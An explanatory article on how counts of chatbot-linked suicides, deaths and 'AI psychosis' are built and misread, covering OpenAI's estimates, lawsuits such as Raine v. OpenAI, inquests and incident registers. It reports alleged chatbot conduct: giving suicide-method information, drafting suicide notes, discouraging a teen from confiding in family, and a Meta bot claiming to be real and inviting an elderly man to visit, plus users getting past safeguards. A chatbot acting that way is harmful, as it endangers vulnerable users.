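# How figures for chatbot-linked deaths and breakdowns are made, repeated and tested

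## What the figures count

Since 2023, families, journalists, lawyers and clinicians have connected suicides, psychotic episodes and other breakdowns with the use of AI chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that converse in ordinary language. In one early case, a Belgian man killed himself in March 2023 after six weeks of messages with a chatbot on an app called Chai. Numbers came later from companies, newspapers, a support group and court filings. A harm figure is any number that someone offers as a count, rate or share of people harmed in connection with chatbots. A linked death is one that a source connects with chatbot use, whether or not the use contributed to it.

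On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". On 6 November, two American legal organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. The Express Tribune reported that four of the alleged victims had died by suicide. The news site Particle.news combined the estimate and the lawsuits in one headline, which begins *OpenAI Says 1.2 Million Weekly Chats Involve Suicidality* and goes on to mention the seven suits.

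Both numbers concern ChatGPT and suicide, but they count different groups. OpenAI's number is a share of living users, identified by what they typed, and a user can be included without having attempted suicide. The other number is a count of people who died and whose families went to court.

### Four claims

People use figures for chatbot-linked deaths and breakdowns to argue that such cases exist, that they are common or rare, that chatbots cause them, or that they are increasing. A figure that supports one of these claims may be useless for the others.

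Showing that chatbot-linked cases exist takes the least evidence, because one well-documented case is enough. Information for Practice's *'ChatGPT Psychosis'* (2025) quotes a New York Times report of nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died.

That tally does not show how common such crises are, because the reporters did not start from a known number of users and check each one. In *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), Joshua Au Yeung, Hamilton Morrin and colleagues in London point out that dramatic cases are more likely to reach journalists, and that figures are lacking for the many people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm. But OpenAI's 0.15% is evidence about frequency, because it is a share of a stated group.

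Saying that a chatbot caused a harm implies that the harm would not have happened without it. Someone who becomes psychotic after weeks of heavy chatbot use might have become psychotic anyway, or might have turned to the chatbot because the illness had already begun. Joe Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, told The Wall Street Journal, in remarks that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that doctors have to look carefully at why a person "coincidentally" entered a psychotic state during chatbot use. News stories can shift quickly from reporting that cases exist to saying that chatbots caused them. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, covered a paper on psychological harm and suicide for Futurism. According to the headline, the chatbots "appear to be causing" the harms, while according to the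 page's summary, heavy use "can be linked to" them.

Other claims describe a trend, such as the statement in The Dallas Express that doctors are treating "an increasing number of patients" with these symptoms. Such a claim needs at least two counts, made in the same way at different times. The two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits in November 2025, and by July 2026 OpenAI faced about two dozen, a number plaintiffs' lawyers expected to reach 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. These counts go by filing date, which can be later than the date of the harm. For example, a mother who sued in June 2026 did so over a death in 2025.

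### Numerators, denominators and units

Every rate has a numerator, the number of cases, and a denominator, the group those cases come from. The three deaths in the Times tally are 6% of the 50 or so crises the reporters found. If the denominator is instead the 800 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week, the rate is about one in 270 million. Neither figure is the risk of dying from chatbot use, because the first leaves out everyone who had no crisis and the second is accurate only if the reporters found every death.

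The head count also depends on the number of users. Au Yeung and colleagues multiplied 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning, by 800 million weekly users and got roughly 1.2 million people. By September 2026, when OpenAI published *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, more than one billion people were using ChatGPT each week. The same 0.15% would now give at least 1.5 million people, and the extra 300,000 would come entirely from growth in the number of users.

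The unit matters as much. OpenAI gave suicide-related figures of 0.15% for users and 0.05% for messages. The message figure also includes implicit signs, so the two differ in definition as well. If ten people send 1,000 messages each and one of them sends five about suicide, that is 10% of the people but 0.05% of the messages. Conversations are a third unit, and one person may have several in a week. The Particle.news headline presents 1.2 million as a number of chats, but it is a number of users.

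Counting lawsuits is a poor way to count deaths, because some suits are not about a death. In February 2026 a judge grouped 12 suits against OpenAI into one proceeding. According to papers published with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the plaintiffs in seven of them had jointly petitioned for this. In four of the seven, relatives were suing over someone's death, and in the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin were suing on their own behalf. Yet the legal news service MLex described all 12 as wrongful death cases in *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Later filings are even more mixed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 new complaints from two days in October 2026. State attorneys general brought eight of them, largely over OpenAI's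 claims that its products are safe, and another is a proposed class action about children's data. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three of the remaining four together, under a headline that mentioned one death.

Other figures count reports, and the number of reports can differ widely from the number of lawsuits or people they cover. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents in which two entries, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025) and *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), appear to concern the same seven lawsuits. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, has a single entry, *Incident 1253*, for OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users show signs of crisis every week.

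It is also impossible to turn a weekly share into a yearly count without knowing how many of the same people are counted in more than one week. If 1.2 million users showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million if they were always the same people and 62 million if they were different people every week. The actual total must be between the two, but the weekly figure alone isn't enough to narrow the range.

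The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a comparable population, regardless of chatbot use. According to the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *Western Pacific Region* page, more than 700,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 13,500 a week. If a tenth of the world's people used a product that had no effect on suicide, about 1,350 of the people who died by suicide each week would still be users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this kind of arithmetic to reach his much-repeated figure of 1,500 a week.

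Ascertainment is the process by which cases are noticed and recorded. Suppose 100 people have breakdowns every year and journalists hear of ten. If publicity leads more families to come forward, journalists may hear of 30 the following year, and the count triples while the number of breakdowns stays the same. Every way of finding cases misses some. A law firm sees people who want to sue. A Danish team searched the records of psychiatric patients, which misses anyone who never sought treatment. Our World in Data's *How do global statistics on suicide differ between sources?* explains that even ordinary suicide statistics depend on what someone wrote on a death certificate.

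### The name "AI psychosis"

Counting cases requires a definition of a case, and the most popular name for these episodes, "AI psychosis", is little help. The term spread through the press and is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis is a disturbed grasp of reality, usually marked by delusions (fixed beliefs that a person keeps despite contrary evidence), hallucinations and disordered thinking. Au Yeung and colleagues find delusions in almost all the cases reported so far, but the other signs only rarely. People come to believe that they have had a spiritual awakening, that the chatbot is conscious or divine, or that it returns their love.

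For that reason some clinicians prefer "AI-associated delusions", meaning fixed false beliefs that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Au Yeung and colleagues themselves write "AI-associated psychosis", because "associated" leaves the question of cause open. A wider term, "LLM-associated psychological destabilisation", runs from mild shifts in a person's thinking to overt psychiatric illness. (An LLM, or large language model, is the software underneath a chatbot.)

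*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) makes the fullest case against the press term, mainly objecting that it covers too much. The paper cites a 2025 definition by Au Yeung and others that includes any onset or worsening of psychological or psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged use of an AI system. Under that definition, a person with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse after long chatbot sessions would count as a case of AI psychosis, even though their grasp of reality is intact. A wider definition therefore puts more cases in the numerator.

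Nielsen and Osler also doubt that the phenomenon is new. People's delusions draw on their surroundings and have long featured machines. An 1810 account describes James Tilly Matthews's belief that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. Nielsen and Osler compare the term "AI-induced psychosis" to "job loss psychosis", which would treat one event in a person's life as the explanation of an illness. Finally, they worry about stigma, because a user who expects to be called "psychotic" may keep quiet about a troubling attachment to a chatbot, and family and doctors then lose the chance to help early.

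There are also arguments for using the label. A familiar label might prompt clinicians to ask about chatbot use when they assess a new psychosis, as they already ask about drugs. Au Yeung and colleagues think that recognition could lead researchers to agree on criteria and regulators to start logging cases. They also think chatbots are distinctive because they help to build the belief, reply by reply, which an air loom could not do. Despite their objections, Nielsen and Osler grant that an eye-catching term puts pressure on companies that face little regulation. Usage remains unsettled. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) keeps the term in quotation marks, but the page's summary refers to "AI-induced psychological harm", which asserts a cause.

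OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show "possible signs of mental health emergencies" related to psychosis or mania. Au Yeung and colleagues convert that share into about 560,000 people, but caution that they cannot tell from the estimate whether those users had a psychosis or AI-associated delusions. The 560,000 figure is therefore not a count of "AI psychosis" cases under any of these definitions.

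### The main figures in circulation

Several of the best-known numbers come from the Human Line Project, a support group for people whose lives went wrong during chatbot use. Irish Tech News quotes the Guardian's totals for the group, which include 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations across 22 countries. Audience Intelligence cites a BBC investigation that put the group's total at 414 documented cases. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* counts clinicians rather than patients, reporting that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experience of patients' chatbot use to The New York Times in January 2026. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, worked with the University of Toronto on a study of 1.5 million conversations. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* reports that the study found severe "disempowerment", roughly the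 distortion of a user's beliefs or judgement, in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

The rows below cannot be added together. One person may appear in a lawsuit, a newspaper's tally and the support group's list.

| Figure | Who produced it | Unit | Period | How cases were found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% with signs of suicidal planning | OpenAI | Users | A given week; published October 2025 | Company's analysis of conversations |
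| 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania | OpenAI | Users | As above | As above |
| 0.15% with signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT | OpenAI | Users | As above | As above |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 with severe "disempowerment" | Anthropic and University of Toronto | Conversations | Sample of 1.5 million | Researchers' analysis of Claude conversations |
| 4 suicides in 7 lawsuits | Two legal organisations | Deaths | Suits filed 6 November 2025 | Families who sued |
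| About two dozen lawsuits over suicide or other self-harm | Court proceedings, via Swift | Lawsuits | Pending in July 2026 | Court filings |
| Nearly 50 crises, with 9 people hospitalised and 3 dead | The New York Times | People | Published November 2025 | Reporters' enquiries |
| 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations | Human Line Project | Suicides and hospitalisations | Total as of March 2026 | Stories that the group collected |
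| 414 cases | Human Line Project, via the BBC | Cases | Running total | As above |
| More than 100 clinicians | The New York Times | Clinicians | Published January 2026 | Clinicians' accounts to reporters |

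## How a single death comes to be linked to a chatbot

A death usually comes to be linked to a chatbot after a relative or friend finds the conversations on the dead person's phone or computer. A lawyer or reporter then reads them and picks out passages. If the family sues, the press covers the suit and the company responds. Much later, a court or a coroner (an official who investigates unexplained deaths) may make a finding. Newspapers and lists of linked deaths rarely wait for a finding, and many cases never reach one.

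### Finding the conversations

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Neither her parents nor her therapist had known she was suicidal. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), the family learned months later that she had told ChatGPT, when her best friend visited, asked to see her laptop and found a conversation nearly 1,800 pages long. If the friend had not asked, official statistics would still include Rottenberg's death, but perhaps nobody would have linked it to a chatbot.

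Adam Raine's parents searched his phone after he died in April 2025. British police examined the phone of Luca Walker, a 16-year-old who died the following month. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) reports on Austin Gordon, who died at 40. His former partner wants people to know about his alleged emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Such evidence is found only if someone has access to the device and thinks to look, so some deaths with a real connection go unnoticed. A search can also suggest a connection where there is none, because so many people now use chatbots that many phones would contain conversations with one whatever the cause of death.

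A complete log shows what the person typed, what the chatbot replied and when, so a reader can check whether a reply contained a crisis line's number or something dangerous. It doesn't record what happened away from the screen or show what the person would have done without the chatbot. It also may not cover all of their chatbot use, since people can delete conversations or use more than one service.

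The company normally has the conversations on its servers, and relatives have whatever they can open on the person's devices. Police may make their own copy if they investigate. Everyone else depends on what these parties release. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR the log, and NPR shared it with a psychologist, Ursula Whiteside. Whiteside thought ChatGPT had responded to Rottenberg's requests without necessarily responding to her state of mind. Few cases get an outside reading like this before a trial, but a reader who already knows that the person died will notice warning signs more easily.

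More often the public sees extracts. The fact-checking site PolitiFact quotes 39 words of a 384-word reply that ChatGPT gave Adam Raine seven months before his death. In it, ChatGPT compared itself with his brother, who had "only met the version of you you let him see". A reader of the extract cannot tell whether the rest of the reply softens the passage or makes it worse.

Numbers taken from a chat log need the same caution. Charbel Habib, who is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias, believes ChatGPT convinced the boy that someone of his character was going to suffer. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, he says the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Anyone with the log could check that count, but it does not show who introduced the words or whether those sessions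 were typical.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who was 16. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. A lawsuit opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs set out what they believe happened and intend to prove. When reporters first cover a complaint, the defendants have not yet answered it and no court has tested it. The coverage can establish what a family has alleged, and sometimes a reporter can check quotations against the chat logs.

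According to the Raines, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and began to confide suicidal thoughts to it in November. At first its replies encouraged him to think positively. They allege that from January 2025 it gave him information about ways to die, and that it later discouraged him from confiding in his mother and helped him draft a suicide note. The Raines accept that ChatGPT also repeatedly advised him to seek help.

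Other allegations concern the company's conduct. The Raines say that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that nobody acted. They also say that OpenAI had removed a safeguard that used to end conversations about suicide, and had shortened the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, to release it early. The chat log records only Adam's conversations with ChatGPT, so establishing how OpenAI tested the model would take internal documents and testimony from employees.

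OpenAI answered in a November 2025 filing, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company called the death a tragedy and argued that a "full reading" of Adam's chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. The company added that he had looked for information elsewhere, including from at least one other AI service, had described reaching out to people who ignored him, and had breached ChatGPT's terms of use by getting around its warnings.

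These accounts do not necessarily contradict each other, because over several months ChatGPT could have referred Adam to help 100 times and also written the replies that the Raines quote. How much the 100 referrals matter depends on how many of his messages called for one and on what else ChatGPT wrote in those replies. It also depends on timing, since a referral in November does not offset a dangerous answer in April. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over a long conversation.

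People who have had suicidal thoughts are at higher risk of suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that he would have lived without ChatGPT. The replies may still have contributed to his death, and someone who is already suicidal may be especially easy to harm. At least part of OpenAI's evidence for his history comes from what he typed to ChatGPT, so both sides are drawing on the same conversations. Other evidence would have to come from people who knew him. OpenAI asked the family for the names of everyone who had supervised Adam in the previous five years and everyone who attended his memorial services. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the requests "despicable".

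The case is now one of 12 that a San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped together in February 2026. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines objected. The judge put all 12 suits on hold until a trial judge was assigned. During the hold, nobody could file motions over discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other.

The lawyers who asked for the cases to be grouped described them as involving "consumers injured or killed through use of" ChatGPT. Their petition circulates in the same file as the judge's order, so a hurried reader could mistake the phrase for the court's. The judge decided only that the cases are complex and suitable for joint handling, and made no finding about injury or cause.

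By August 2026 the proceeding had a judge, Ethan Schulman, who approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). On 1 December, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 suits in the group. More than 15 months after the Raines sued, no judge or jury has decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

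### Encouraged, informed, failed to intervene or merely used

The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son, gave him information and failed to intervene. In other deaths linked to chatbots, the chatbot's alleged role is narrower, so different evidence is needed to show that it mattered.

The main allegation in the case of the Belgian man who used the Chai app is that its chatbot, Eliza, encouraged his belief that he could sacrifice himself in exchange for AI saving the planet. He was in his thirties and had become extremely anxious about climate change. Most of what the public knows comes from his widow's account and the messages she chose to share with journalists. She is a valuable witness because she knew him and saw him change, but she could not observe what he would have done without the app.

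Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters. She alleged that he had become intensely attached to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones* and withdrawn from other people, and that in their last exchange the chatbot urged him to "come home". Encouragement can be hard to identify in such a message, because a boy who had talked of suicide could understand it as an invitation to die even if the program generated it only to continue a romantic story. The chat log contains no direct evidence of how Setzer understood it.

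Rottenberg's case is mostly about a failure to intervene. Using instructions from Reddit, she had ChatGPT act as a therapist named Harry. When she wrote that she was having suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and listed steps to take, including seeing a professional and calling 988, the American crisis line. Reiley told NPR that a human therapist would have asked how likely Rottenberg was to act on the thoughts, and that ChatGPT never did. ChatGPT also did more than fail to intervene, because it wrote a suicide note for her at her third request, after refusing twice.

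Reiley argues that the chatbot gave her daughter somewhere to put her despair. Without it, she thinks, more of that despair would have reached her daughter's friend, parents or therapist, "and she might be alive today". The claim is plausible, since Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she hid from everyone else. But many people hid suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed, and both Reiley and Whiteside describe how ashamed Rottenberg was, so she might have told nobody. Her parents decided not to sue, so her death appears in no count of lawsuits.

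Some people use a chatbot only to look up information. Police in Surat, India, said that two young women who died in March 2026 had both searched for information about suicide on ChatGPT. A search history alone cannot show that the chatbot mattered in such a case. That would take evidence that it supplied something the person could not easily have found elsewhere, or supplied it when a delay might have saved them.

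The link can be weaker still. Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death* is about Charlotte Leader, a 23-year-old whose body lay in her flat in northern England for about a year. The last activity on her phone, in July 2024, was a set of messages asking ChatGPT for help, and police noted that she had no other contacts. Detectives found no clear sign of suicidal intent, and the pathologist could not determine how she died. The messages are evidence of how alone she was, but they do not suggest that ChatGPT had any part in her death.

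A chatbot can contribute more directly to an accidental death than to some suicides. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who had begun having episodes of confusion, fell while hurrying to catch a train and died of his injuries. He was going to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was real and invited him to visit. He would almost certainly not have set out without those messages. But none of the reported messages were about death, and a count of suicides alone would exclude him.

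The category also depends on who describes the case. The Raines allege in their complaint that ChatGPT became Adam's "suicide coach". *The Trial of ChatGPT* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), which discusses the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI and other cases, refers to an adolescent who learned to bypass the chatbot's guardrails. Someone compiling a list from the complaint would record Adam's death under encouragement, while someone using OpenAI's answer might record it as misuse.

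### What the Character.AI settlement left open

Garcia's suit against Character.AI went further than the Raines' has, but it ended without a finding on cause. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. When a company asks a court to dismiss a suit this early, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, summarized the ruling accurately when it wrote that "we sufficiently alleged" that Google, a co-defendant, had helped Character.AI while knowing of the dangers. Garcia would have had to prove that allegation later in the case.

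In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and suits by several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective, whether it worsened Sewell's state of mind or whether he would have lived without it. Settlements usually involve money and no admission of fault. Companies settle claims they expect to lose, but also claims they might well win, because a trial is expensive and can make internal documents public. Families may settle to avoid years of hearings about a child's death. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about the cause of Sewell's death, and by ending discovery it may have kept better evidence from the public.

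If one of the California cases reaches a jury, the jurors will probably have to decide whether ChatGPT was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under California law, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. A jury could therefore accept that Adam Raine was suicidal before he used ChatGPT and still find OpenAI liable. In March 2026, state court verdicts in New Mexico and California held social media companies liable for harm to minors on comparable claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

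### What a coroner can find

In England and Wales a coroner can reach a conclusion about a death without anyone suing. The coroner holds an inquest, a public hearing to establish who died and when, where and how. The law bars coroners from attributing blame, and the Chief Coroner's annual report for 2023 stresses that their role is to investigate, not adjudicate. Many inquests end with a short conclusion such as "suicide", or "open" when the evidence supports nothing more definite. A coroner can also give a narrative conclusion, which describes in a few sentences how the person died and can name things that contributed.

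The best-known example involving online material is the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, who died in 2017 aged 14. According to the Children's Commissioner for England, she had seen thousands of posts about self-harm and suicide on platforms including Instagram and Pinterest. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022) reports that he found the posts had contributed to her death in a "more than minimal way".

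"More than minimal" is the legal threshold for naming a contributing cause, and a coroner must be satisfied that the cause probably met it. Walker's conclusion therefore establishes that online posts were one of the causes of Molly's death, alongside depression. It does not establish that they were the main cause or that she would have lived without them, nor does it make any company liable. It is still far stronger than an allegation in a complaint, because an independent official reached it after hearing evidence.

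Coroners can also warn an organisation about a continuing danger by sending it a "prevention of future deaths" report. In *Leo Barber*, Gritt (2025) sent one to Google's British and Irish business after an inquest recorded a suicide, though no chatbot was involved. The recipient must reply within 56 days. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs Prevention of future deaths PFD report* (2022) explains that the recipient decides what action to take, if any. Such a report records a coroner's concern about future risk, not a finding about what caused the death.

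No inquest or court verdict reported between the start of 2025 and early December 2026 appears to have found that a chatbot caused or contributed to a death. This is only weak evidence that chatbots are harmless, because the main lawsuits have not reached trial and many inquests get no press coverage. Some coroners also have neither the person's chat logs nor a reason to ask for them. In the United States, where most of the lawsuits are, the officials who certify deaths mainly classify them by type, such as suicide or accident, and seldom examine what influenced the person.

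At least two English inquests have heard evidence about ChatGPT. One, into Charlotte Leader's death, ended with an open conclusion. Another, in March 2026, concerned Luca Walker, whose parents had not known he was struggling. Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide* summarises the police evidence that he had asked ChatGPT about suicide shortly before he died, and had got past a prompt to seek help. The inquest also heard about other pressures in his life. The coroner recorded a suicide and said he had no power to order changes to the product.

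The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on the same death, *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026). According to its summary, labelled "AI generated", ChatGPT's failure to keep harmful information from the boy "directly contributed to his death". The coroner recorded a conclusion of suicide and was not reported to have found that ChatGPT contributed.

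## How cases are added up in lists and registers

Luca Walker's death is listed in the OECD's monitor but not in Wikipedia's "Deaths linked to chatbots". Any total has to start from lists like these, so it depends on which cases the compilers accept, how they hear of them, and whether they notice when two reports concern the same person.

### Wikipedia's list

Volunteers maintain the Wikipedia list. It covers incidents in which contact with a chatbot "has been cited as a direct or contributing factor" in a suicide or other death, so a relative's lawsuit or a police statement is enough for a case to be included. The counts below come from a version that cites an article of 1 November 2026. That version has 28 entries covering 41 deaths.

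Fourteen of the 41 were suicides of people who had confided in a chatbot or talked with it at length, including Adam Raine, Sewell Setzer and Sophie Rottenberg. The two women in Surat also died by suicide, but police mentioned only searches for information. Three more deaths involved both suicide and violence. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself. A soldier shot himself during a bombing in Las Vegas, and police shot a man who ran at them with a knife, a death the list classes as "suicide by cop".

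Three other users died, though none was reported to have wanted to die. Thongbue Wongbandue died after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. A 19-year-old died of an overdose after asking ChatGPT about the drugs he was taking, and a woman in Seattle had a fatal seizure after ChatGPT drew up a plan for reducing her medication.

Other people killed the remaining 19. In the Maine and Connecticut cases, the alleged link is that long sessions with ChatGPT may have fed the killer's delusions. In other cases, the killer or suspect had asked a chatbot practical questions. The gunman at Florida State University asked ChatGPT about weapons and timing, and a Welsh teenager asked DeepSeek's chatbot a similar question before killing his mother. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which accounts for eight of the 41 deaths, is on the list because OpenAI has been criticized for giving no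 warning. The company had banned the attacker's account months earlier over posts about gun violence but had decided not to call the police.

| Rule for including a death | Deaths on the list |
|---|---|
| A court or coroner is known to have found that a chatbot contributed | 0 |
| Suicide after conversations with a chatbot | 14 |
| Any suicide by someone who had used a chatbot, including the three during violence | 19 |
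| Any death of someone who had used a chatbot | 22 |
| Any death on the list, including victims of other people's violence | 41 |

The broadest total is almost three times the number of suicides after conversations. It might suit someone studying how often chatbots come up when police or families look into a death. It is the wrong number for studying whether long conversations can deepen a suicidal crisis, because it includes murder victims who may never have used a chatbot. Some of the classifications are also debatable. The entry for one 17-year-old is mostly about information that ChatGPT gave him, and grouping him with the Surat women would reduce the 14 to 13.

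### The AI Incident Database

The human editors of the AI Incident Database try to keep reports separate from events. They call an article or court filing a "report" and the event it describes an "incident". According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database then held more than 750 incidents documented by over 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. Adam Raine's death is Incident 1192, with nine reports attached.

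*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current rules. A lawsuit or a regulator's response counts as a later stage of the original incident, not as a second one. To admit a case, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This is a fairly demanding question about cause, but editors answer it from press reports and court papers, and Atherton and McGregor state that the database does not adjudicate every factual claim. An entry therefore means that, if the sources are right, a chatbot made a difference to the harm, which is why so many entry titles contain "allegedly" or "reportedly".

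This procedure prevents most double counting, but the number of incidents is still not the number of deaths. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Allegedly Reinforced Delusions Before Greenwich, Connecticut Murder-Suicide* is one incident with two deaths. The database's index page *ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation* includes the deaths of Raine, Rottenberg and Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer from Montreal, as well as a single entry for OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis. Under the 2026 guide, editors would normally leave out an aggregate claim that they cannot break down into identifiable events. There is some case for keeping this one, because the estimate is a year older than the guide and its entry also cites press reports of particular people who were hospitalised or died. Still, a researcher who counted incidents under that heading would count a teenager's death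 as one incident and an estimate covering hundreds of thousands of living people as another.

Lists also date some deaths by when the family went public. Rottenberg died in February 2025, but the AI Incident Database files her death under 18 August, when The New York Times published her mother's essay, and explains the choice in an editor's note. Wikipedia files Carrier under the date of her mother's lawsuit. A chart of linked deaths by month, drawn from either source, would partly show when families went public rather than when people died.

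Atherton and McGregor expect coverage to overrepresent prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They also warn against using incident counts as safety rates without a sound measure of how many people were exposed. A company with a billion users can have more recorded incidents than a small competitor even if its product is safer.

### The OECD monitor

The OECD's monitor does similar work almost entirely by machine. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as of September 2025. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one classifies each remaining event as an incident, meaning that an AI system "directly or indirectly" led to harm, or a hazard, meaning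 that it plausibly could. The larger model also labels the individual articles, and the event takes their most common label.

Another model then writes the title and summary from three of the articles and fills in details such as the country and type of harm. To catch duplicates, software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and the model checks whether any of them describes the same matter. OpenAI made all these models, and its chatbot features in most of the cases, but the resulting text does not appear to favor the company. The OECD says it does not independently verify the articles.

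The monitor collects articles for about four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to be recorded as a separate event. A lawsuit over a death generates news for years, so the same death could be counted more than once.

Raine's death has at least four OECD records. *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) dates from the week his parents sued. Within days, Chinese-language coverage led to *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths Through Harmful Reinforcement* (2025), which combines his case with Soelberg's. Its title mentions two deaths, but its summary describes three, because Soelberg killed his mother as well as himself. OpenAI's reply in court that November led to *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025). *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards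 in California* (2026) followed his mother's call for new legislation in April 2026.

Soelberg's case also has its own record, the OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025). The seven lawsuits of November 2025 already had two apparent entries, and the OECD's *Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Encouraged Suicides, Leading to Harm and Legal Action* (2025) seems to be a third.

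The opposite error also occurs, when one record covers several cases. The OECD's *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* (2026), for example, combines a Californian student's overdose, two poisonings in South Korea and a shooting in Florida. Counting records would therefore count some deaths more than once and miss others, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

The labels are also unreliable in how they treat articles about the same event. The November 2025 record on Raine gathers dozens of articles about a single court filing, in which OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. For some of them, the machine-written explanation is that the chatbot "directly led" to the harm, while for the article by the Japanese agency Jiji it is that causation is in dispute and the piece merely adds context. Four Japanese regional newspapers ran the story under the same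 headline, so they were probably printing one agency report. Because the most common label is used, a report printed four times is counted four times. The record also contains an unrelated article about how American retailers advertise to AI shopping tools.

Some errors concern basic facts. According to the OECD's *Canadian Mother Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Role in Daughter's Suicide* (2026), the "incident occurred in San Francisco", where OpenAI has its headquarters. Alice Carrier lived in Montreal, so a count by country using this entry would place her death in the United States instead of Canada.

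For anyone who relies on the summaries, the more serious problem is that the models turn statistics and studies into harmful events. The OECD record *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* includes an article on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania. The machine-written note describes the data as "showing a direct or indirect causal link" between ChatGPT and harm, though the estimate contains nothing about cause. The record also includes two opinion pieces. Another OECD record, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, lists a study of Danish psychiatric records as an incident in its own right. Editors following the AI Incident Database's guide would class such a study as an "issue", a concern without a specific event.

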